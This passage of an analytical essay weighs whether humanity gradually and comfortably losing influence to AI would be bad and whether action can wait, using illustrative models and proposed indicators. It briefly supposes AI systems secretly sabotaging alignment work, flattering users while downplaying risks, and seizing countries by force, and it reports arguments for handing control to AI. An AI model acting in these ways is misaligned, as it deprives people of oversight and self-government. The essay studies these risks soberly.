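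People can object to a comfortable loss of influence in two ways. The intrinsic objection is that powerlessness is bad in itself, even if nothing else goes wrong. The instrumental objection is that powerlessness leads to other bad things, such as later suffering. Someone who makes only the instrumental objection has to show that those other things are reasonably likely.

### If only welfare matters

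The simplest argument for a small loss starts from welfare, meaning how well people's lives go for them:

- An outcome is good to the extent that the lives in it go well.
- In a comfortable loss of influence, people's lives go well.
- So a comfortable loss of influence costs little.

Losing influence to AI could still be a serious loss even if nobody suffered, because people might have had much better lives if they had kept their influence. The argument that the loss would be minor has to assume they wouldn't have. That may be true, since people who govern themselves have started plenty of wars and a capable AI might start none.

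Philosophers also disagree about what makes a life go well. If welfare is just pleasure and the absence of pain, losing influence seems to do little harm when nobody suffers. Robert Nozick attacked that view of welfare in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by imagining a machine that gives people any experience they like while they float in a tank. He thought we would have reason to refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do things, not just feel that we are doing them. A comfortable future under AI is much less extreme than the tank, since people would have real friends and gardens, but they would have little say in how their society develops.

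If welfare instead means getting what one wants, the argument depends on whether people want to live like this, and many Americans apparently don't. In *Building an unpopular world*, the essayist Ruxandra Teslo (2026) reports a Blue Rose Research survey of just over 2,000 adults about the futures that AI companies describe as success. In it, 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions. A world without work appealed to only 20%.

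Teslo thinks people sense that such futures would take away their leverage, even if they can't name the idea. Some respondents may just have worried about how their rent would get paid. Respondents who have never lived without work could also be wrong about whether they would like it. The survey is decent evidence that a comfortable loss of influence would go against what people want now, but much weaker evidence about what their grandchildren would want.

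### What happened to the aristocracy

Matthew Barnett made a historical argument for a small loss in January 2025. His comment appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum a few hours after Kulveit and his co-authors posted a summary of their paper there. It can be set out like this:

- The aristocracy lost relative power in the industrial revolution.
- This wasn't a bad thing, because aristocrats' own lives did not have to get worse and most other people's lives got better.
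- People who lose relative power to AI would be in a similar position to the aristocrats.
- So a peaceful loss of human influence would not have to be a bad thing either.

Barnett expects that people could trade peacefully with AI systems that have their own aims, to the benefit of both. He also thinks these systems may be moral patients, beings whose interests matter for their own sake. He would extend to AI the attitude of most parents, who are glad to see their children grow up and pursue their own goals.

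Other people use the same history as a warning. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) responds to the hope that people could live off the work of AI systems by owning the capital. Aristocrats once owned almost all capital and controlled politics, yet within one or two centuries they became a minor or irrelevant force. Duvenaud made the same comparison in his interview with Wiblin, saying that the English aristocracy had the land and the connections and could see what was happening, but mostly missed out on the new wealth.

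Barnett could accept all of this, because the warning is about whether owners will keep their influence, and he is asking whether losing it would matter.

His analogy is weakest on who gains. The decline of the aristocracy looks good in hindsight largely because millions of other people became richer and freer. If AI systems gained the influence that people lost, it would matter a great deal whether those systems could experience anything, which nobody knows. 80,000 Hours lists the possible gradual replacement of people by AI systems with no conscious experiences among the ways the future could lose most of its value.

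Aristocrats also ended up in a better position than people might after losing influence to AI. A duke who lost his privileges became one citizen among millions, with the same vote as his former tenants. He could take a job in a bank, and his children could marry into the families that had overtaken his. People would not become the equals of far more capable AI systems in this way. In France and Russia, revolutionaries killed many aristocrats, so the history doesn't reliably show that a group can lose its power and stay comfortable.

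### Handing decisions to something wiser

AI systems might govern better than people do. Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that an aligned AI, one that pursues what people want, could be much better in all these respects. He cares much more about whether decisions are good for people, or are what they would have wanted, than about who makes them. On this view, leaving humans in charge might be like letting a ten-year-old make big decisions, and refusing to hand over control to an aligned AI could be a grave mistake.

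Davidson is partly defending delegation, and people can delegate decisions without losing influence. A patient who lets a surgeon operate keeps control over her body, because she chose the surgeon and could have refused. Davidson expects that people with wealth or official positions could still use honest AI advisers to push for decisions that served them. Humans would then make very few decisions but keep a good deal of influence. His argument for handing over decisions is strong, but it is a less convincing reason to give up the power to take them back.

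Some people in the AI industry do expect to hand over that power. Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) describes a "handover" in which humanity gives a godlike AI control of its future and people live on in comfort, with no say over where their civilisation is going. Someone who builds AI at one of the big companies told her that he didn't prefer this outcome but could see no other once superintelligence existed. He still thought it much better than his real fear, that everyone might die.

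It is hard to say how common this view is. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she published her essay, so her estimate is a rough impression. As the title of Williams's post suggests, Anthropic's chief executive has rejected the idea.

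Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that a godlike AI was benevolent. EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026) summarises a related point, that people who had given up oversight could not know whether the AI was still using its power in their interests. She also asks how people would remain useful to one another, and when most of humanity would have consented to any of this.

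The objection about consent holds even if the AI is perfectly kind. It may apply more strongly to gradual disempowerment than to the deliberate handover Teslo describes, which people could at least vote on. A majority might vote for a handover, but John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all his later freedom. A permanent handover would also give up the freedom of people not yet born.

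Teslo and the man she spoke to may disagree less than it seems. He was comparing handover with extinction, and by that standard the loss is small, while she was comparing it with a future in which people still govern themselves. Whether such a future is achievable is a separate dispute. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) dislikes handover but thinks that every alternative he knows of, except not building superintelligence, is worse or too unstable to last.

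### A kind master

Suppose an enslaved man has a master so kind that he never gives an order. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that the man is still unfree, because his master could interfere in his life at any moment and nothing would stop him. Pettit calls having this power over someone domination, even if the person who has it never uses it.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies the idea to superintelligence:

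- People are unfree if something has the power to interfere in their choices without regard to their interests.
- A friendly superintelligence would have that power over everyone.
- So people who lived under it would be unfree, however well it treated them.

Sparrow compares these people to the pets of kind owners. He objects to their position itself, and would object even if the kindness lasted forever.

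Every government has an army that could crush its citizens. Pettit argues that it doesn't dominate them if elections, courts and a watchful public can force it to respect their interests. People who had lost their influence would have no such control over AI. But a religious believer could point out that an all-powerful god dominates everybody by the same standard, and that she has never felt this as a loss. Someone who shares her attitude can accept that people would be unfree in Pettit's sense and still deny that this would be very bad.

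Domination also fits a single superintelligence better than it fits gradual disempowerment. Pettit holds that only an agent, such as a person or a company, can dominate, not a system or network. If thousands of firms and public agencies each ran their own AI, people might have very little power without any agent dominating them.

Alexis de Tocqueville's worry fits that situation better. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), he imagined a new kind of despotism, an immense but mild power that would look after people's needs and pleasures. It would rarely force anyone to act, but it would cover society with small, complicated rules that gradually softened people's wills. He thought it would resemble a parent if it prepared people for adulthood, but that it would try to keep them in childhood.

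One reply to Davidson's comparison is that adults make big decisions for a ten-year-old partly so that she can grow up and make them herself. If adults have an interest in running their own lives as well as in how their lives turn out, then a power that permanently runs things for them takes something from them, even if it does the job better. This reply won't persuade someone who cares only about results.

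Zhou (2026) puts the objection more personally in the essay *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, recoiling from a future in which "loving, paternalistic intelligences" do everything essential. He describes a friend who prompted Claude for a couple of days and got a world record in a computer game he had never run. Many readers will share Zhou's feeling that something is missing from that record. But the friend missed out on achievement, and people could lose a lot of that while keeping all their political influence.

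None of this shows how bad losing influence would be in itself. The experiments in which people put a price on control and on elections suggest that most participants value influence for its own sake, but that many would trade it for enough money. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that powerlessness would ruin an otherwise excellent life.

### Why contentment is weak evidence

People living in a comfortable future might say they were happy with it. Jon Elster gave a reason to be careful with such reports in *Sour Grapes* (1983). He argued that people often stop wanting what they cannot have, without noticing that this is why they stopped. So a contented person may still have lost something she would have valued had it been within reach.

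The economist Amartya Sen discussed a health survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of widows did, although the widows were among the most deprived people in the region. Sen thought they reported so little illness because they had learned to expect very little. A doctor could have examined the widows to find out how ill they were, but there is no similar examination for how much someone has lost by having no say over their society.

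The same reasoning also weakens the case against a world without work. Americans who reject such a world grew up in one where work brought income and respect, so their attachment to work may itself be an adaptation. A medieval peasant might have been just as unable to imagine a good life without a lord. When people's preferences have adapted to their circumstances, their contentment is a poor reason to conclude that nothing is missing, but the adaptation doesn't show that something is missing.

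Elster's work suggests a way to test whether people have stopped wanting influence only because they can't have it. If so, the wish should return when they can fulfil it. Researchers could let residents of a town with AI-run services take over some of the decisions for a year and then ask whether they wanted to continue. If residents who had tried both chose the AI, that would be much better evidence that the loss is small than the contentment of residents who had never had the choice. The test would have to take place while people could still get their influence back.

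### Mistakes that nobody could correct

People could remain comfortable for ever while something else went badly wrong:

- Every society so far has made serious moral mistakes that its members did not recognise at the time, and ours probably does too.
- Correcting such mistakes requires somebody who can see them and change course.
- If people permanently lose their influence, they can no longer do this.
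- So some of today's mistakes could last indefinitely.

Slavery lasted for thousands of years in societies where many free people lived well. A comfortable humanity might similarly overlook the suffering of animals, or of AI systems if they turn out to be conscious. This objection is instrumental, but unlike most such objections, it applies even if people themselves stay comfortable.

AI might correct mistakes better than people do. It might notice that a practice is cruel long before the public would, and an AI that kept learning about ethics would be much safer in this respect than one that permanently enforced the values of 2026. But AI could also make mistakes that people don't notice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that extended use of AI systems weakens the mental abilities people need to oversee them. Tocqueville similarly doubted that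 people who had stopped running their own affairs could still choose good leaders.

This loss of skill may be preventable. Mitchell and her co-authors propose designs and workplace rules that would keep people in practice while they supervise AI agents at work. The loss of control might also be temporary. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that AI systems might hand decisions back after a while, and concludes that people shouldn't dismantle their own decision-making institutions in the meantime. Getting decisions back would make the loss much smaller if those institutions still worked, but a parliament might not work after fifty years without making a real decision.

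The stakes are highest in the very long run, because people might occupy only a small part of what civilisation becomes. 80,000 Hours worry that fierce competition between digital agents could dominate the future. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, explained that undirected evolution might keep producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation while gradually eliminating everything people would consider worth having. For example, agents that spent time on friendship or music could lose out to agents that only worked. A few billion people might live happily on Earth while the rest of the future contained almost nothing of value.

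Whether this counts as a loss depends on how much one cares about what could have existed instead. A voter who cares about her children and grandchildren may reasonably not worry about it. For someone who thinks the distant future matters as much as the present, it could be the largest loss of all.

### When comfort depends on goodwill

The remaining argument is the only one here that depends on people eventually losing their comfort. Kulveit and his co-authors worry that institutions that no longer needed people would look after them only out of goodwill or good design, so the comfort might not last.

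Barnett has a good answer to the general worry about losing influence to AI. Each of us is already far weaker than everyone else combined, but we don't live in constant fear, because the law protects us. Many retired people live comfortably on savings and pensions. He expects property rights to protect people in the same way when AI systems are much more powerful than humans.

But retired people can vote, and the workers who pay for their pensions expect to grow old too. The law protects weak individuals partly because nearly everyone is weak on their own and wants the same protection. AI systems that never needed a pension would not have this reason to keep paying for ours. They would need another, such as a lasting concern for people that their developers had built into them. If developers could build in that concern reliably, the institutions would treat people well without needing them,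 and the argument would fail. The argument is strongest if the concern differs slightly from what developers intended, or if competition rewards the systems that care least about people.

Even a small risk adds up over time. If people's comfort had a 1% chance of ending in each decade, it would have about a 60% chance of lasting 500 years (0.99 to the power 50). Self-government is risky as well. If a humanity that kept its influence had a 2% chance of destroying itself in each decade, it would have only about a 36% chance of lasting that long, and depending on a kindly AI would be safer. The insecurity argument therefore succeeds only if depending on goodwill is riskier than governing ourselves.

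A rough calculation can combine the intrinsic loss with the risk that comfort will end. Let a future in which people keep their influence be worth 100, and assume for simplicity that it is safe. Let *i* be the amount that powerlessness takes away in itself, and *q* the chance that the comfort later ends in a disaster that leaves nothing of value. The expected loss is *i* + *q* × (100 − *i*). Here are the results for some invented values:

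| | Comfort certain to last | 10% chance that it ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Powerlessness costs nothing in itself | 0 | 10 |
| Powerlessness costs 10 | 10 | 19 |

On the same scale, a sudden takeover that killed everyone would rate 100. A comfortable loss of influence would be about a fifth as bad if powerlessness rated 10 in itself and the comfort had a 10% chance of ending in a disaster as bad as the takeover. Only someone who thought powerlessness was harmless in itself and was sure the comfort would last could rate the loss at zero. People who disagree about whether powerlessness is bad in itself could still agree on the 10% risk, and that risk alone would make the loss at least 10, which is a lot if 100 stands for everything humanity might ever have.

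## Whether action can wait until harm appears

A large loss is not urgent if people could prevent it just as well ten years from now. Someone could accept that losing influence to AI might be very bad even while people remain comfortable, and still prefer to work on other problems until people began to suffer. Whether that is reasonable depends on how likely the loss is and what people could still do about it by then.

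### The case for waiting

Davidson argues for waiting in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes he wrote after spending a couple of days with the paper by Kulveit and his co-authors. He contrasts a gradual loss of influence with a sudden AI takeover or a coup by people who use AI. Work on those is urgent, he argues, because by the time anyone could see one coming, it might be too late to respond, and whoever was behind it would be resisting. He thinks people could study a gradual loss as it unfolded and respond much more effectively than they could today, with help from powerful AI as long as it wasn't sabotaging them. And if everybody was losing the means to live, they would have an enormous incentive to fix the problem.

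Davidson also doubts that everybody would lose their influence if developers solved alignment, so that AI systems pursued what people wanted. People would no longer earn wages, but some would still own capital, and AI could invest it for them. As paying customers, they would also have a lot of say over the culture that AI produced. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask a truthful AI where things were heading, and a group that small could probably agree to stop it. Davidson therefore expects power to end up with a few people. He guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment.

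He finds it more plausible that everyone could lose influence to AI systems that were somewhat misaligned but didn't seek power. But he suspects that this partial misalignment wouldn't last. Millions of AI systems, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person, could spend years working on alignment while people were losing influence. Alignment would probably improve if the systems did this work honestly, and if they secretly sabotaged it, the danger would be the familiar one of AI that seeks power.

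The argument about incentives is much weaker if nobody suffers, as Davidson found when he tried to make the best case against his own view. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, with most customers choosing AI that flattered them and played down distant risks. The people in charge didn't stop the loss of human influence, partly because they weren't going to die and so had little selfish reason to. He found this story more convincing than he had expected, though still not very likely. In the discussion below his post, he also accepted that AI advisers might fail to warn people about a future that was merely far worse than it could have been. Comfortable people might not demand even a late response, as hungry people surely would.

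### Would formal power still count?

Kulveit replied below the post, and the dispute was partly about what "aligned" means. He uses the word for AI that does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between the developer's wishes reasonably well. He thinks such AI could still disempower people, but agrees that it couldn't if "aligned" meant carrying out what humanity as a whole would want after careful thought. Davidson still disagreed, answering that even with the weaker meaning he would worry much less about a gradual loss of influence than about AI that seeks power.

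Kulveit and Davidson disagree about whether people who own property and hold office would keep the power that normally comes with these positions. Kulveit pointed out that property rights depend on a state to enforce them. Davidson asked why people would depend on the state any more than they do today. A commenter who answered on Kulveit's behalf said that a worker who loses her savings can go on earning, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. This is a good reason to think that losing property rights would do more damage in a world without wages, but it doesn't show that the loss would be more likely.

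The same commenter said that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, so they missed some of the largest gains. That changed for Anthropic in November 2026, when it sold shares to the public, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. As another participant objected, though, such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people, so they could explain why some people fall behind others but not why people fall behind AI.

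Kulveit used the British monarchy as an example of formal power without real power. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has hardly any say over them, whereas medieval monarchs had a lot of say over customs duties and could spend the money. A shareholder in an economy run by AI might similarly receive an income in her own name without controlling where it came from.

Another participant objected that kings did not lose their power peacefully. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed, James II was deposed, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers to Parliament without a fight because they knew what had happened to kings who resisted. By analogy, AI systems would take over a few countries by force and the others would then surrender, which sounds more like a sudden takeover than a gradual one. Somebody else added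 that medieval kings had never been as powerful as they claimed, because they depended on nobles who could remove them.

The history weakens the idea that people lose power without noticing, but it is less reassuring about waiting to act. Charles I saw clearly what he was losing, yet Parliament already controlled London and the navy by the time he went to war.

Davidson also expected customers to control culture, but Kulveit replied that culture largely determines what customers want. His example was anonymous Twitter accounts that people in India and Pakistan run for money. They influence debate on the American right and even, he thought, the opinions of Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times as rich as the people posting. Davidson answered that people would own the AI that produced culture, and that anyone it harmed badly would lose influence to people it hadn't harmed. Another participant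 thought money might matter less than Kulveit feared. Even if groups on the side of humans paid for only 1% of the material AI produced, that 1% might be about as engaging as the rest, and people could choose it if they preferred it.

Davidson's best question was how the leaders of the United States, China and the big AI companies would lose their power if they had honest AI advice. One of Kulveit's co-authors suggested that such a leader might knowingly accept a bargain in which he stays rich and powerful for a hundred years and his AI then gets full control of what he leaves. Each leader who accepted would make it harder for the others to compete without doing the same. This is a possible answer, but nobody in the discussion showed that it was likely.

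But most people are not among those leaders. Davidson finds the argument far more convincing as an account of how most people could gradually lose their influence while a few owners and officials kept theirs, without any of those few setting out to seize power. His factor of ten is about whether those few would lose their power too. Ordinary voters would have lost their influence in either case, so the factor doesn't measure their chances of keeping it.

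### Would people fight back?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and his co-authors describe plenty of feedback that speeds up the loss of influence but none that slows it down. He argues that people decide what a technology means for them, then organise and fight over it. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers smashed threshing machines in the early 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. He also thinks a uniform, worldwide loss of influence is unlikely because countries differ. The European Union has strong traditions of protecting workers, and China's government tightly controls how companies deploy AI.

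Jedlička adds that people may respond to advanced AI before it exists. He uses the term "social singularity" for a break in social life caused by expecting a technological breakthrough, whether or not the breakthrough arrives. So if a forecast of disempowerment alarmed enough people, their response could help prevent it.

This is a strong criticism of any scenario in which society slides smoothly towards powerlessness, but it is weaker against the version in which people remain comfortable. Much of the resistance that Jedlička describes comes from people who have lost jobs or income, and he expects it mainly where governments fail to compensate them. In the comfortable version, governments have compensated them generously. He does mention one source of resistance that comfort might not remove. Psychologists call it reactance, the motivation people feel to restore a freedom they value when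 something seems to threaten it, but it would arise only if people noticed the threat.

Resistance also works best while people are still needed. A screenwriters' strike hurts a studio that has no other source of scripts. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before a sudden revolt. He also accepts that people could lose control permanently even if they lived peacefully with AI. His argument gives reason to doubt confident forecasts of disempowerment but little reason to wait, because he expects people who act on early warnings to help prevent it.

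Even a painful episode might not lead governments to deal with the cause. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario in which governments rush to provide emergency relief whenever an industry visibly collapses, while people's role in the economy keeps shrinking. Elections continue, but representatives approve whatever the algorithms recommend. The paper gives no evidence that this will happen, though the scenario fits the finding that American voters reward disaster relief and ignore preparation.

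### What the probability estimates cover

Duvenaud is much more pessimistic than Davidson. In August 2025 he told Wiblin that he put the probability of doom by 2100 at 70–80%, by which he meant a world that had lost almost everything he values, even if people were still alive. He did not divide this figure between acute and gradual disempowerment when Wiblin asked. He thinks the most likely future combines the two, with people losing some of their influence gradually before alignment fails or a faster takeover happens.

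His estimate also depends heavily on his values. He expects competition to replace people with something that cares about growth and little else. He said his estimate would be only 5–10% if he thought a world of flourishing competitors was good in itself.

Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated an additional 50% chance that people would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that led to human extinction. He placed four-fifths of that probability between 2030 and 2040. Mowshowitz expects gradual disempowerment even if every AI system does what its developer and user want, and he knows of no good solution.

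These estimates cover different outcomes, so they conflict less than they seem to. Suppose someone puts the chance of extreme power concentration or a misalignment catastrophe at 65%, and the chance that alignment is solved but everyone still loses their influence at 6.5%. The first is ten times the second, which matches Davidson's ratio. If she regards all of these outcomes as doom and they don't overlap, her total is 71.5%, which matches Duvenaud's estimate.

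All of these estimates are personal judgements. There are no past cases to count and no tested model to calculate from, so a difference between 5% and 50% mostly reflects different beliefs about how the world works. Even if Davidson's ratio is exactly right, it isn't enough to decide when to act, because a less likely risk can be more urgent if delay does more damage.

### A simple model of when to start

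The damage from delay depends on how quickly people lose their leverage. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) analyses this with bargaining theory, in which each side's share depends on how well it could do without a deal. In John Nash's solution, the two sides choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains compared with no deal. If they are dividing money, each gets what it could have had without a deal, and they split the rest equally.

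Suppose people can produce nothing alone but can produce 100 together with automated firms, and the two sides split equally whatever they gain by working together. If the firms could produce 10 without people, the gain is 90 and people get 45. If the firms could produce 90 without people, the gain is 10 and people get 5. People get less because the firms can produce more without them, even though they may be just as skilled and hard-working as before.

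People disagree about how fast this will happen. The paper cites the economics writer Noah Smith, who argues that most people might still have well-paid jobs even if AI were better than them at every task. He makes an exception for a world where energy can easily be turned into computing power, because starving people to make more AI could then be profitable.

An illustrative model can show why the speed matters so much. Let the chance that action succeeds, if it begins in year *t*, be people's understanding of the problem multiplied by their remaining leverage:

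success = *K*(*t*) × *L*(*t*)

*K*(*t*) = 1 − 0.8e^(−0.3*t*)

*L*(*t*) = e^(−λ*t*)

The numbers in this example are invented. Understanding starts at 20%, passes 80% by year 5 and reaches 96% by year 10. Leverage starts at 100% and falls at a rate set by λ. People lose about 5% of their remaining leverage each year if λ is 0.05, and about 26% if it is 0.3. Harm first becomes visible in year 10.

Waiting helps as long as understanding grows by a larger percentage each year than leverage shrinks. The best time to start is when the two rates are equal:

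0.24e^(−0.3*t*) ÷ (1 − 0.8e^(−0.3*t*)) = λ

Solving for *t* gives:

best year = ln[0.8(0.3 + λ) ÷ λ] ÷ 0.3

| λ | Leverage lost each year | Best year to start | Success if action starts then | Success if it starts today | Success if it waits for harm in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 5.7 | 64% | 20% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 3.9 | 51% | 20% | 35% |
| 0.3 | 26% | 1.6 | 31% | 20% | 5% |

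If leverage falls slowly, Davidson is nearly right. Waiting for harm only reduces the chance of success from 64% to 58%, and acting today would be a bad mistake because people wouldn't know what to do. If the incentives that come with visible harm made the later effort 10% more effective, waiting would be as good as starting at the best time. If leverage falls quickly, those incentives would have to make the effort about six and a half times as effective.

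Someone who must either start today or wait for harm should start today if people lose more than about 15% of their leverage each year. Someone who can start in any year should wait at least a little unless people lose about 70% a year. Hardly anyone in the dispute expects leverage to fall that fast, so the model partly supports Davidson's preference for learning first, but it doesn't support waiting for harm before acting.

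Help from AI changes this less than one might expect. If AI let people learn more than three times as fast, the 0.3 in the formula for understanding would become 1. With λ at 0.3, the best time to start would then be slightly earlier, after 1.2 years, and the chance of success from starting at the best time would rise from 31% to 53%. Waiting until year 10 would still give only a 5% chance, because by then people would know what to do but have too little influence to get it done.

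Economists have studied a similar trade-off for climate change. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best if people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast tipping points favour early action. The paper reports that under realistic assumptions, the danger of irreversible change usually outweighs the benefit of waiting, which supports introducing a carbon tax soon. Climate economists have measurements to put into their models, but nobody has measured λ, so nobody can yet say which case AI resembles.

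The model also leaves out that people learn about AI partly by using it, and that using it may reduce their leverage. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) compares learning by waiting, which delays a technology's benefits, with learning by scaling it up, which risks making a dangerous technology irreversible. It proves that an adjustable cap on how fast a company can expand a technology gives the best guaranteed result, however the company learns. A government that could enforce such a cap could slow the loss of leverage while it kept learning, instead of choosing between a full response today and none until harm appears. A single country might find this hard if its rivals had no cap.

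*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes a tax on the use of AI models and argues that governments must pass it before they lose their reasons to look after citizens. It compares the danger to that in countries that live on oil money, including Saudi Arabia, and describes most of their citizens as desperately poor. But most Saudi citizens live fairly comfortably and have little say in how their country is run, so Saudi Arabia is a better example of how people can lack influence and still be comfortable. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and remained one, which gives some support to the idea that institutions should come before the money.

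But taxing AI could also reduce people's leverage. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if a state raises its money from AI and distributes it to citizens, they come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. A government that acted too early, with little understanding, might restore people's incomes while speeding up the loss of their influence.

### Signals that could come before harm

If people stay comfortable, harm may never appear, and waiting for it would then mean never acting. Anyone who wants to wait therefore needs a different signal for when to act.

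Deciding what that signal should measure is hard. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines humanity's control as people's collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine their future. No person or office holds this capacity, so there is nobody to ask whether it is still intact. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest thinking of influence on a scale from 0 to 1, but accept that any score would depend on which kinds of influence count and whose interests they serve. A single score would also hide how unequally people shared the remaining influence.

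Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the economy, culture and the state separately. Some of their indicators would be fairly easy to collect, but each could mislead:

| Indicator | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|
| AI's share of national income, counted separately from labour and capital | AI may be making workers more productive without replacing them |
| Share of major company decisions that AI mainly makes | A manager who approves everything still counts as the person deciding |
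| Spending by AI systems that nobody supervises | A shopper may have set the budget and be happy with the results |
| Share of widely consumed material that people mainly created | People may direct AI closely, or copy what it produces |
| Complexity of laws | Laws were hard to read long before AI wrote any |
| How far votes and other democratic methods change outcomes | Nobody can observe what would have happened if people had voted differently |

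The paper leaves open what level on any of these measures would indicate danger, and how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence. Duvenaud told Wiblin that one of his co-authors, Deger Turan, was working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. He called building one a very hard problem, because its makers must define what a group of people wants and then work out whether the group could have got it.

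The indicator with the best data is labour's share of income, the percentage of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* gives the official US figure as 52.8% for the second quarter of 2026, down from 63.9% in early 2000 and the lowest since records began in 1947. The share kept falling in the third quarter, when it was 1.6% below its level a year earlier, a drop of a little under one percentage point, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026).

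Most of the fall in U.S. workers' share of national income happened too early for today's AI to have caused it, though the fall looks like the kind of warning Kulveit and his co-authors would want. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the share peaked at 66.2% in 1960 and has mostly stayed between 54% and 57% since 2010. In *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), the economist Gregory Daco says that recent productivity gains also predate AI. Suppose a legislator had decided in 1960 to act once the share had fallen by a quarter. By the middle of 2026 it had fallen by a fifth, so she would be close to acting, mostly because of changes other than AI.

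The figures also change after publication. Indeed Hiring Lab reported the share for the first quarter of 2026 as 54.1%, but later data put it at 53.7%. That revision is nearly half the size of the past year's fall, so a trigger based on one quarter's figure could go off by mistake.

One advantage of labour's share over measures of harm is that it can fall while people get better off. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported that hourly pay and benefits rose by 1.3% after inflation in the year to the end of 2025, even as labour's share reached what was then a record low. Someone watching only pay would have seen nothing wrong. But labour's share leaves out income from stocks and pensions, and it doesn't measure the influence people have by voting. It could fall to 10% even in a country whose citizens owned the machines and firmly controlled their government.

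A more direct measure of human influence is how often people can overrule AI and how often they do. No government appears to publish either figure. Regular drills would show whether staff can still overrule an AI system, which a count of past reversals would not. But a hospital could pass every drill and still have no real choice about using the system, because of competition from other hospitals.

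*Who's in Charge?* also suggests checking whether teams of people and AI produce work that reflects different values from the work of people working without AI. The mixed teams might still win because they are faster or better. Researchers could give the same tasks to both kinds of team and compare the results. A difference wouldn't always be bad, since people might prefer the new values on reflection, but a growing difference would be a reason to find out who was really making the choices.

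If some combination of these measures could track leverage even roughly, it would be a much better trigger than harm. In the illustrative model, suppose people agree in advance to act when their leverage has fallen by a quarter. They don't need to know beforehand how fast it will fall:

| λ | Year the trigger goes off | Success with the trigger | Best possible success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.8 | 64% | 64% |
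| 0.1 | 2.9 | 50% | 51% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 30% | 31% |

The trigger works well because it goes off sooner the faster leverage falls. Even if people took two more years to notice and respond, their chance of success with λ at 0.3 would be 28%, compared with 5% if they waited for harm.

A fall of a quarter suits the invented numbers as a trigger but might not suit the real ones. Any trigger based on a fall needs a baseline, though, and people can't go back later to measure the leverage they have today. A government that thinks the main response can wait could still start the drills now in a few hospitals and tax offices, and decide before the results come in how large a fall would make it act.

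## Choosing how to present the risk to the public

A government is more likely to start drills if voters ask for them, and voters can't ask for protection from a risk they have never heard of. To inform them, a campaigner could warn about extinction, jobs, children or people's own dependence on AI. She could also describe gradual disempowerment directly, as a threat to self-government, meaning people's ability to decide together how their society develops.

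A campaign against gradual disempowerment works only if it leads to measures that preserve people's leverage. The message that attracts the most attention may not be the most useful, because it could lead to measures that don't preserve that leverage.

### Which messages people find compelling

The Seismic Foundation compared several of these messages in a survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

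Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, so each message came up a little over three times per person on average. As in a ranking, respondents had to choose between messages, picking the most and least compelling of each four.

Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. People were more likely to pick messages on the other three themes as the least compelling, and existential risk came last. It ranked last or second to last in most groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth. People aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to inequality, perhaps the theme closest to a loss of influence.

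Each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular message could make the whole theme look unpopular. Mental health did badly largely because of a message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without it, people would have picked mental health messages as the best about as often as the worst.

The foundation had already argued on psychological grounds that campaigners should talk about jobs and children, so it would be useful for someone with no stake in the result to repeat the test. The survey also measured which messages people preferred, not whether they would act on them. This matters most for jobs, the winning theme, because people in the foundation's focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

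None of the tested messages described people who lose their influence while staying comfortable. So campaigners can't learn from the test whether a message about self-government would do as well as one about jobs or as badly as one about extinction.

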